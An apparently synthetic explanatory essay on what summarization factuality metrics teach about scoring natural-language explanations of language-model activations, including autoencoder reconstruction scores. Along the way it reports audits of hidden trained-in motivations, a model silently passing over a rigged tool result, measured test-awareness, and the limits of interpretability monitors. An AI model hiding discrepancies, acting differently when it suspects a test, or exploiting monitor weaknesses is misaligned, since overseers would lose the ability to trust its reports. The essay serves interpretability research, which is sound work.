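# What summarization factuality metrics teach about scoring explanations of model internals

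## Summaries, activations and what it means to be faithful

Factuality metrics measure how far a machine-written summary agrees with the text it condenses. Researchers in automatic summarization developed them after noticing that their programs wrote fluent summaries containing invented facts. Since 2025, other researchers have tried several of these metrics on machine-written explanations, in ordinary English, of what goes on inside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude. Like summaries, these explanations tend to get the topic right but the names, numbers and events wrong. They are harder to check, because anyone can compare a summary with its source document, while the source for an explanation is a long list of numbers that nobody can read.

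### What a summary answers to

A summarization program can work by extraction, copying out the most important sentences of a document, or by abstraction, composing new sentences. Most of the trouble comes with abstraction, because a program that chooses its own words can choose wrong ones. A grader can compare the result with a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same document, or with the source text. A summary is "faithful" if it agrees with the source text, whether or not the source is correct. If a news report gives the wrong date for an election, a faithful summary repeats the wrong date, and a summary that adds the right date from somewhere else is unfaithful.

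A statement in a summary is therefore supported if the source states or implies it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unsupported otherwise. The last two are errors, and *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a news report of a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A faulty summary put the quake in "central Italy" and reported at least seven deaths and more than 100 injuries. The survey counts "central" as contradicted, because the word in the report is "north", and the casualties as unsupported, because the report mentions none.

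Both labels are open to argument. Lucca is in Tuscany, which geographers usually place in central Italy, so a quake just north of it might well count as being in central Italy. The report does mention that there were no immediate reports of injuries, which is hard to reconcile with a hundred injured. Even with the document available, a grader needs some background knowledge and judgement.

Such errors were common when the field began studying them. Huang and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 that found them in up to 30% of summaries from abstractive models. Researchers still use the vocabulary from that period, though the models are long obsolete.

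### Activations, and three ways of putting them into words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds an activation for each token, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they encode what the model is processing but are hard to decode. Because a model carries information forward from earlier tokens, the activation at the last word of a passage can reflect the whole passage. Information missing from that activation may still be in another one, a few layers later or at an earlier word.

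The oldest way of describing such numbers in words is the feature label, a short description of what activates one neuron (a single unit of the network) or learned feature across many texts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, recalls a famous obstacle to labeling neurons, one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. They trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts into features, and then they or a language model labeled each feature after looking at the inputs that activated it most. Cammarata now disputes that the second model is necessary, and reports that after ordinary improvements in architecture 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image network are easy to interpret. This disagreement matters little for scoring,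 because labels for neurons and for learned features are both general statements about many inputs, not based on one particular text.

A newer kind of explanation describes a single activation, taken at one point in one text. The model that writes the description is called a verbalizer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that turns the description back into an activation. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), is trained together so that the reconstructed activation is close to the original. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model, called an activation oracle, that receives an activation together with a question ("Is this a positive sentiment?") and answers the question.

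NLA explanations start out as summaries. Before the main training begins, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer to take an activation and summarize the text the target model had read up to that point, without seeing the text itself. These summaries are short paragraphs under bolded topic headings, and the explanations keep that layout through the end of training.

Other explanations are accounts of why a model acted. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. After reading NLA explanations at several points in the transcript, the researchers came to believe that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had drawn on that stored answer. They then checked this account with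 attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. Such an account combines several descriptions with a causal claim, and the causal claim needs separate evidence.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation of a model's internals is faithful when it agrees with what the model represents or does. Two other qualities are easy to mistake for faithfulness.

Plausibility is how right an explanation sounds. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic describes a case where it misleads. A model may have picked up various facts about a user without concluding from them that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself and answer "Irish". The answer would be plausible, and perhaps true of the user, but the oracle would have made the inference rather than the model. Anthropic warns that, at worst,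 oracles might "confabulate plausible guesses". The tone of an answer doesn't help readers spot these guesses. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often guess wrong without indicating that they are guessing.

NLA explanations have the same problem, in a form that summarization researchers would recognise. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a work that would fit such a passage but that this one did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were like this, related to the context but not in it. A reader who judges claims by their plausibility will miss these errors, which a check should catch.

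An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something. This standard has strong advocates. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Smith and seven colleagues in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work that directly solves problems. NLAs do well by this standard. Anthropic tested them in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator has to find a hidden motivation that researchers have trained into a model. With NLAs but no access to the training data that implanted the motivation, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

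That is good evidence that the explanations carry information about the model, but weak evidence that any one sentence in them is true, because an investigator can follow a true theme to the right answer even when many of the details are false. Something like this happened with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations repeatedly suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The same researchers caution that NLA explanations clearly invent specifics in case studies like this one.

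A faithful explanation can also be useless. A correct statement of a text's topic tells nothing new to a person who has the text.

### What a claim can be about

Suppose a language model has read this much of a text:

> The committee met in Oslo on 9 March and elected Ingrid Dahl as chair. Dahl then thanked

A researcher takes the activation at "thanked", and a verbalizer produces an explanation that makes five claims:

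- (a) the text is a report of a committee election;
- (b) the meeting was in Bergen;
- (c) the new chair is Ingrid Dahl;
- (d) the model expects a list of colleagues next;
- (e) the model suspects it is being tested.

Claims (a), (b) and (c) are about the text the model read, so they can be judged in the same way as claims in a summary. The text supports (a), which gives the gist, and (c), which gives a specific detail. It contradicts (b), since the committee met in Oslo. Anyone with the source text can check all three in a few seconds.

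Even so, the text is only a stand-in for the activation. The verbalizer was never given the text, and researchers want to know whether the explanation matches the activation. Claim (b) might be wrong because the verbalizer incorrectly decoded an activation that does encode Oslo. Or the activation at "thanked" might hold only something like "a Norwegian city", and the verbalizer filled in a likely one. Comparison with the text marks (b) as an error in both cases, without distinguishing them. An explanation may also omit a true statement about the text because the activation at that token no longer carries it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this possibility when discussing a text-classification score that rises only from 83% to 86% during training.

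Claim (e) is about what the activation contains, so it is not refuted by the fact that nothing in the two lines of committee minutes suggests a test. Activations can hold information that appears nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They gave an activation oracle activations from prompts that did not contain the word and asked it what the word was. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

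A related experiment provides evidence against the suspicion that a verbalizer merely recovers the input text and rephrases it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, showed each model only a name (such as "My name is Maria Silva"), and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but a model with no oracle training scored only about 5% on the open models, and the input contained only a name, not the facts being asked about.

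In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it into the model. Nobody has planted a suspicion of being tested in the model that read about Ingrid Dahl, or made sure that it has none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a model's true belief about whether it is in a test is unobservable. The best they can do is vary the input in ways that ought to raise or lower the suspicion, and check whether the explanations change accordingly.

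Claim (d) is about how the model uses the information in the activation. If the model expects a list of colleagues, this activation should help produce one in the words that follow. On a weaker reading, where the activation only carries the information that such lists often come next, (d) would be a claim about contents. Letting the model finish the sentence is an incomplete check, because a list of colleagues might come from some other part of the computation. To test use, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output responds.

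Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did that with a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA explanation at the line break pointed to a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. They also note that the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change may have simply made that word more likely without affecting any plan. Use can therefore be tested, but only by experimenting on the model, whereas (b) can be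 checked with a quick look at the page.

### Audits and monitors

These distinctions matter in practice because developers already act on such explanations. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the result that drew most attention was a claim of type (e). In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

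Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves overseers with less written reasoning to read. The update adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's production monitors now use these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits "are poorly understood".

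Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes rather than for single claims, but a monitor cannot always do this. To test whether a transcript showed awareness of being a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if a grader found such awareness in any of them. Under that rule, if one explanation in a hundred mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about two transcripts in five would be false alarms. The low rate of flagged transcripts in Claude.ai traffic shows that such mistakes are far rarer there. But the rule also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Most likely the explanations described the text correctly, and the grader mistook a claim about the text for one about the model.

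## Word-overlap scores and the invented facts they missed

Long before anyone tried to check individual claims, researchers scored a machine's summary (the candidate) by counting the words it shared with a reference summary. The usual tool was ROUGE, a package that Chin-Yew Lin released in 2004, and it was still the default fifteen years later. ROUGE was fast and took little compute, but it did not compare the candidate with the source text.

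### Counting shared words

The simplest variant, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the candidate and the reference share. Dividing this count by the length of the reference gives recall, the fraction of the reference that the candidate covers. Dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision. The usual score, F1, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

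Suppose the reference is the first sentence of the committee minutes: "The committee met in Oslo on 9 March and elected Ingrid Dahl as chair." Three candidates get these F1 scores:

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee met in Bergen on 9 March and elected Ingrid Dahl as chair | No | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Ingrid Dahl met in Oslo on 9 March and elected the committee as chair | No | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
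| Ingrid Dahl is the group's new head | Yes | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The Bergen sentence matches 13 of 14 words, so its one false word lowers its score very little. The sentence in which Dahl elects the committee has a perfect ROUGE-1 score, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The true paraphrase shares only "Ingrid", "Dahl" and "the" with the reference. Some of its low score is fair, since it leaves out the place and the date, but "head" lowers the score as much as a false word would. Word overlap also handles negation poorly. Huang and colleagues point out that "I am having vacation in Hawaii" shares nearly all its words and word pairs with its own negation.

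In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) try to fix how metrics treat paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two older word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding here is a list of activations that BERT, an early language model, computes for a token in its context. For each token in the reference, the program finds the candidate token with the most similar embedding, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Recall is the average of these highest similarities, precision is the same average computed from the candidate to the reference, and F1 combines the two as before. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high values, so Zhang and colleagues also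 offer a rescaled score, (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the raw score and b is the average for random pairs of sentences.

Soft matching gives credit to paraphrases, but it can also give credit to wrong details. Changing Oslo to Bergen removes a whole match from ROUGE-1. Before rescaling, it reduces that word's credit in BERTScore by roughly the difference between 1 and the similarity of two Norwegian city names in the same sentence, probably a small amount. BERTScore is better than ROUGE-L at detecting changes in word order. Zhang and colleagues tested both on pairs of sentences that differ by swapped words, like flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERTScore reached about 0.69 and ROUGE-L 0.54, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation of true from false paraphrases gets 1.

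The main evidence offered for BERTScore was that it agreed with human judgements of the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. That test did not include summaries, and a summarizer has more room to invent than a translator, who has to follow the original sentence by sentence. People still cite the agreement to support other uses. For example, *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a case study on air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires, uses BERTScore to assess generated text and mentions its high correlation with human judgement.

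### What readers found

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of summaries that 13 systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail news articles. Five people rated each summary for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency with the article. The correlation between ROUGE and consistency was between 0.03 and 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding reference summaries did not help, and with ten of them the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.03.

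They also read 200 summaries and found factual errors in 60. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a 16-year-old who had opened fire at a school. In the summary, Olson was the one who opened fire. A sentence like this can be false even when nearly every word in it comes from the article.

A larger study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), classified such errors. It used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the journalist's one-sentence introduction serves as the reference summary. The study took 500 articles, each with summaries from four systems plus the journalist's own sentence. Each of the 2,500 summaries went to three trained annotators, who marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. They labeled each stretch as an intrinsic error if it misused material from the article, or an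 extrinsic error if it brought in something from outside. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

By that strict rule, 73–79% of the machine summaries were unfaithful. Of all the machine summaries, 17–20% had intrinsic errors and 63–72% had extrinsic errors, and some had both. Extrinsic additions can be true, so annotators checked the unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google. Only about one in ten of the best system's unfaithful summaries was correct.

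Later writers, including Huang and colleagues, treat intrinsic errors as contradictions and extrinsic ones as unsupported additions, which is only roughly right because an extrinsic error can also contradict the source. One system turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith", and Maynez and colleagues count "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name is not in the article, even though the article contradicts it. Bergen also comes from outside the text and contradicts it. For checking explanations, whether the source contradicts a claim or only fails to support it matters more than where the word came from, because an unsupported claim, unlike a contradicted one, might still be true of the activation.

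The full "Nigel Goldsmith" sentence also scored well despite being false. It called him the leader of UKIP, a rival party, and said he had been elected mayor of London, when the Conservatives had only chosen him as their candidate. Its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100, above the best system's average of 38.4. Over all the summaries, the correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.19 for BERTScore, and 0.43 for a program that tested whether one text follows from the other.

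The references were part of the problem. By the same strict rule, 77% of the journalists' sentences were unfaithful to their own articles, mostly because the journalists had added background from their own knowledge. To get references that agreed with the articles for *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) had to edit about 90% of those they used from XSum and 30% of those from CNN/DailyMail. Correcting a summary can lower its score against such references. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a program that replaces invented names in finished summaries. On the summaries it changed, ROUGE-L fell from 38.6 to 36.6 and BERTScore from 91.6 to 91.1, while a question-answering measure of faithfulness rose from 22.5 to 25.6.

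### Sorting the errors, then testing the metrics

A low correlation shows that a metric is poor, but not which errors it misses. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors into seven types and then asked which metrics responded to which. Applied to the committee minutes, the types look like this:

| Type | Example |
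|---|---|
| Relation | The committee dismissed Ingrid Dahl as chair. |
| Entity | The committee elected Astrid Berg as chair. |
| Circumstance | The committee met in Bergen. |
| Coreference | The committee met in Oslo. She became chair. (No woman named before) |
| Discourse link | The committee elected a chair and then met in Oslo. |
| Out of article | Dahl is the first woman to hold the post. |
| Grammar | The committee Dahl elected have Oslo. |

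Three annotators judged whether each sentence in 2,250 summaries from nine systems was factual and, if not, what was wrong with it. They found at least one error in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of those from CNN/DailyMail. Information not found in the article was among the most common errors on XSum, as were wrong entities and pronouns on CNN/DailyMail. *FEQA* (2020) similarly reports that systems trained on XSum invented more information, while those trained on CNN/DailyMail contradicted the article more. A metric can therefore look good or bad depending on which dataset its makers chose to test it on.

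Pagnoni and colleagues then compared the metrics with these labels. They first removed differences between systems and between collections, because a metric can appear to track errors when it only gives lower scores to a collection that happens to contain more of them. The remaining correlations with the human judgements were weak for every metric. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.14. BERTScore's precision, this time measured against the article instead of a reference, had 0.27, higher than any of the metrics designed for factuality. One of those, FactCC, did better than BERTScore when only the order of the scores counted (0.30 against 0.24).

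BERTScore's advantage came mainly from detecting out-of-article and grammar errors. It correlated only weakly with errors in relations, entities and circumstances, and ROUGE-L's correlation with those errors was negative. The difference between error types makes sense because an invented event adds many new words to a summary, while wrongly placing a meeting in Bergen adds only one.

On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual, but 74% agreed with the majority on the type of error when all three had judged a sentence wrong. The breakdown by error type is therefore less certain than the overall result.

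Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions that a valid factuality metric should meet:

- It has bounds, with a low score for an unrelated summary and a high one for a correct summary.
- Its score falls as errors accumulate.
- This holds for all common types of error.
- It also holds across different kinds of text.
- The scores agree with human judgements.

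Most of these conditions do not require people to label machine summaries. Gabriel and colleagues inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and scored the results against the source documents. On BBC articles, for errors other than wrong names, ROUGE-1 rose from 10.6 for the original summaries to 10.9 with three errors. BERTScore fell, as it should, from 83.8 to 83.3. But a random summary of another article scored 80.1, so inserting three errors lowered BERTScore only about a seventh as much as using an unrelated summary. They report a correlation of −1.00 between BERTScore and the number of errors, but they calculated it from three averages, so it establishes the direction of the change and does not measure its size.

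The artificial errors were also easier to detect than real ones. On 250 machine summaries of BBC articles, BERTScore had a correlation of −0.17 with the number of errors that annotators found. On 250 summaries of conversations, the correlation was 0.03, slightly in the wrong direction. A metric that fails the insertion test is probably useless for factuality, but one that passes still needs to be tested on errors made by real systems.

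### Shared topic or shared information

Two texts can share many words without making the same statement. "Ingrid Dahl thanked the committee in Oslo" leaves out the election, yet its ROUGE-1 score against the reference is 0.57, twice that of the true paraphrase. Deutsch and Roth (2020) tested how much of an ordinary score comes from this kind of overlap in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*.

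Deutsch and Roth used news summaries in which experts had already marked every phrase that expressed the same information as a phrase in the reference summary. ROUGE and BERTScore both pair words in a summary with words in the reference, so Deutsch and Roth could check whether each pair lay inside phrases that meant the same thing. On average, such pairs made up 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of BERTScore. The 25% is generous, because when ROUGE could pair a word in several ways, they chose the pairing that most favoured ROUGE.

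A second analysis sorted the pairs by grammar. Nouns, names and other topic words accounted for 71% of the ROUGE score, and function words such as "the" for 55% (the categories overlap). Verbs matched together with their subject or object, which express who did what, accounted for 2%. The 2% is probably too low, since ROUGE does not match "ran" with "sprinted", and a phrase like "the Turkish journalist" carries information without a verb. The experts' markings avoid this weakness and support the same conclusion. Deutsch and Roth also found indirect signs of the problem in ten other metrics, all of which agreed more closely with ROUGE than with the experts' scores.

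Overlap scores are easier to defend for comparing systems than for judging single summaries. Deutsch and Roth also found that ROUGE had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings of systems when they averaged scores over all of a system's summaries, compared with 0.49 for single summaries. Random mismatches in wording cancel out over many summaries, and a system that finds the right topic more often may well be better in other ways. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, the system with the best ROUGE score was also the most faithful. But the order of their other three systems by ROUGE-1 was exactly the reverse of the order by faithfulness, though the ROUGE differences were too small to be significant. Matching noun phrases alone gave Deutsch and Roth a correlation of 0.79, so even the good result for averages required little more than matching the topic.

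Word overlap also gives some idea of coverage, which a check for false claims does not. Maynez and colleagues note that a system could pass such a check every time by copying the first sentence of the article, and they recommend pairing the check with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. An explanation of an activation could similarly pass by stating only that the text is in English.

### Words to compare an explanation with

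Explanations have no obvious reference text, since nobody can write a perfect description of an activation. A researcher could use the source text, but claim (e), "the model suspects it is being tested", would then share only the word "the" with the committee minutes and score close to zero whether it was true or false. Comparing a reconstructed activation with the original requires no reference text, and may be the closest counterpart of overlap. A score that mostly measures topic would be a poor filter for false claims anyway, since most of those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in NLA explanations fitted the context.

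The method researchers used to test the metrics is easier to borrow. An annotator with the source text can label claims (a), (b) and (c) the way Pagnoni and colleagues labeled sentences, marking Bergen as a circumstance error and the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as an out-of-article error. Anyone who proposes a new score for explanations can then compare it with those labels for each error type. They can also replace Oslo with Bergen in a correct explanation and measure how much the score falls, if at all. Labels for claims (d) and (e) have to come from experiments on the model.

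## Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the activation

An NLA has a built-in score, which measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's description, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from that description. But like ROUGE, the score is much more sensitive to a text's topic than to its individual facts, and a learned reconstructor introduces some problems that ROUGE doesn't have.

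### How the two models learn

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. For the Claude NLAs, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor processes the explanation, and a simple learned formula converts its state at the last token into a predicted activation.

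A fresh copy responds with nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train it on summaries, a stage known as the warm start. To get the summaries, they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each text that a language model would rely on most to predict the next words. The last item must describe the very end of the text. The reconstructor also has a warm start, in which it learns to produce the activations from these descriptions.

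The main training uses no supplied descriptions. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation h. The reconstructor turns each explanation z into a predicted activation ĥ(z), and the error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². All activations are scaled to length 1, so the error depends only on their direction. The verbalizer's reward is essentially the negative of this error, and reinforcement learning makes explanations with small errors more likely. At the same time, ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to predict the original activations more closely. A penalty for drifting away from the warm-start wording helps keep the explanations in readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising.

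Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, then the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6–0.8. Progress is slow because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

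After the warm start, no step in this procedure compares an explanation with the source text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two attempts to give the reconstructor a harder task by having it rebuild activations from five layers of the target model instead of one, but neither had a clear benefit.

### True claims and near misses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to check the claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations against the source texts. Claims about a theme were true 64% of the time, claims naming an entity 28%, and claims about a detail such as a quotation 24%. So a claim like (a), that the text reports a committee election, is more than twice as likely to be true as one that names a city or a person. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

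The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy in individual texts, and they consider the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

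Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this ordering reflects how close each claim is to the text, and that true claims do best only because they are usually the closest. This could happen with the committee minutes. Deleting "the meeting was in Bergen" removes the false city, but also the true information that there was a meeting and that it was in Norway. Deletion measures everything a claim contributes, so a false claim could get credit for the true information it contains.

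They argue more broadly that a description can identify a state without explaining it. They imagine an explanation with two parts: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region. If so, the second part could be deleted, or replaced with a false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. They also compare two descriptions of Texas. "The state where Dallas is" helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to the capital, Austin, and "the Lone Star State" does not, but both would score the same if the reconstructor needed only to know that the state was Texas.

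These are idealized cases, and words about a model's reasons sometimes do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, the rebuilt activation shifted enough to steer the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the score depends on where such a word moves the activation, not on whether it describes the state correctly. Their reply seems right for claim (e), "the model suspects it is being tested". The reconstructor learned which activations go with those words mainly from how the verbalizer uses them, and nobody has checked whether the verbalizer uses them accurately. The deletion experiment does not help here, because all the deleted claims were about the source text.

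### Changing one fact, or all of them

Changing a claim is a cleaner test than deleting it. Dingeto (2026) ran this test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. A judge model picked out specific claims and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto scored each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original activation, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

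The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10. When an earlier judge model edited claims, it often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some of the content in the activation. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be encoded in the activation only 28% of the time. If specific claims were detected at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

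Dingeto also changed whole explanations in various ways:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Grammatical words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstructor evidently responds to meaning more than to exact wording. Dingeto concludes that the gist carries the score.

An experiment on another model, Qwen 3.6-27B, seems to show the opposite. A researcher took 400 explanations and replaced the names, numbers and quotations in each with others of the same kind, leaving the topic and style words alone. FVE fell by an average of 0.219, more than half of the NLA's original 0.413. Replacing the topic and style words instead lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was even larger for Anthropic's released NLAs, where FVE fell by 0.394 when the specifics were replaced and by 0.103 when the topic and style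 words were. In one Qwen explanation, changing Bing Maps to Stripe Payment and Redmond to Austin, along with the other specifics, lowered FVE by 0.89, while changing "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario" lowered it by 0.003. Yet a judge model had rated about 90% of the Qwen NLA's specific claims as unsupported by the source text.

These results are compatible because the edits differ in size. If an explanation mentions Bergen and Ingrid Dahl, both names suggest Norway, so Dahl's name still suggests Norway after Bergen is changed to Nairobi. If both names and every other specific detail are changed, the explanation describes an election in another country, and the rebuilt activation changes too. Small losses can also accumulate: twenty edits that each lower the score by 0.01 would give no grounded claims by Dingeto's count, but together they could lower the score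 by 0.2. Some of the swaps also changed the gist, since Bing Maps suggests a text about maps and Stripe suggests one about payments.

False details can still carry information. A verbalizer that writes "Bergen" when the text names another Norwegian city is wrong about the city but right about the country. One that writes "James" where the text has "Mike" still conveys a man's name, and probably an English-speaking setting. A reconstructor can learn to use this general information and ignore the rest. The two experiments used different models and scores, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but neither gives any reason to trust a single name just because the whole explanation scored well.

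The activation itself may be part of the problem. Dingeto fitted probes (simple linear decoders) to the activations. The probes scored about 6% on specific facts and 18% on gist, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. If the activation at "thanked" no longer holds "Oslo", naming it cannot raise the verbalizer's reconstruction score. Some of the missing facts turn up later in the network. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the true word was among the 50 that the model's output stage ranked highest. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA used and 10.1% of the time at layer 27.

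The score does respond to single words when an activation encodes them. Dingeto trained a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, so that simple probes could read certain words from its activations. Explanations of those activations scored about 0.30, and replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. But someone who chose the least damaging false word could make the same kind of replacement and lower the score by only 0.022.

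### An NLA that starts from false statements

If false details can carry information, an NLA might work even when its explanations contain little else. One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by corrupting the warm start. The researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text, then write related but entirely false statements instead of stating those features. The rest of the training was unchanged.

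After the warm start, the NLA with the false start had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives final FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. However, a judge model accepted only 0.7% of the claims from the NLA with the false start, compared with 7.6% from the normal one. Even the normal figure is very low, perhaps because the model and the training set were small, so the size of the difference may not carry over to larger NLAs. Still, the experiment shows that an NLA can reach an FVE of 0.68 with almost no true claims.

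One possible reason is that Claude kept quoting the last words of each text correctly, even when it made up everything else. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, matters most for reconstruction. Consistent with this, an NLA whose warm start used only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. However, *NLA thought anchors* reports that on maths problems the first sentence matters most. The other possible reason is the Bergen effect. Claude's false statements were related to the texts, so a reconstructor could learn which kinds of text tend to produce which kinds of falsehood.

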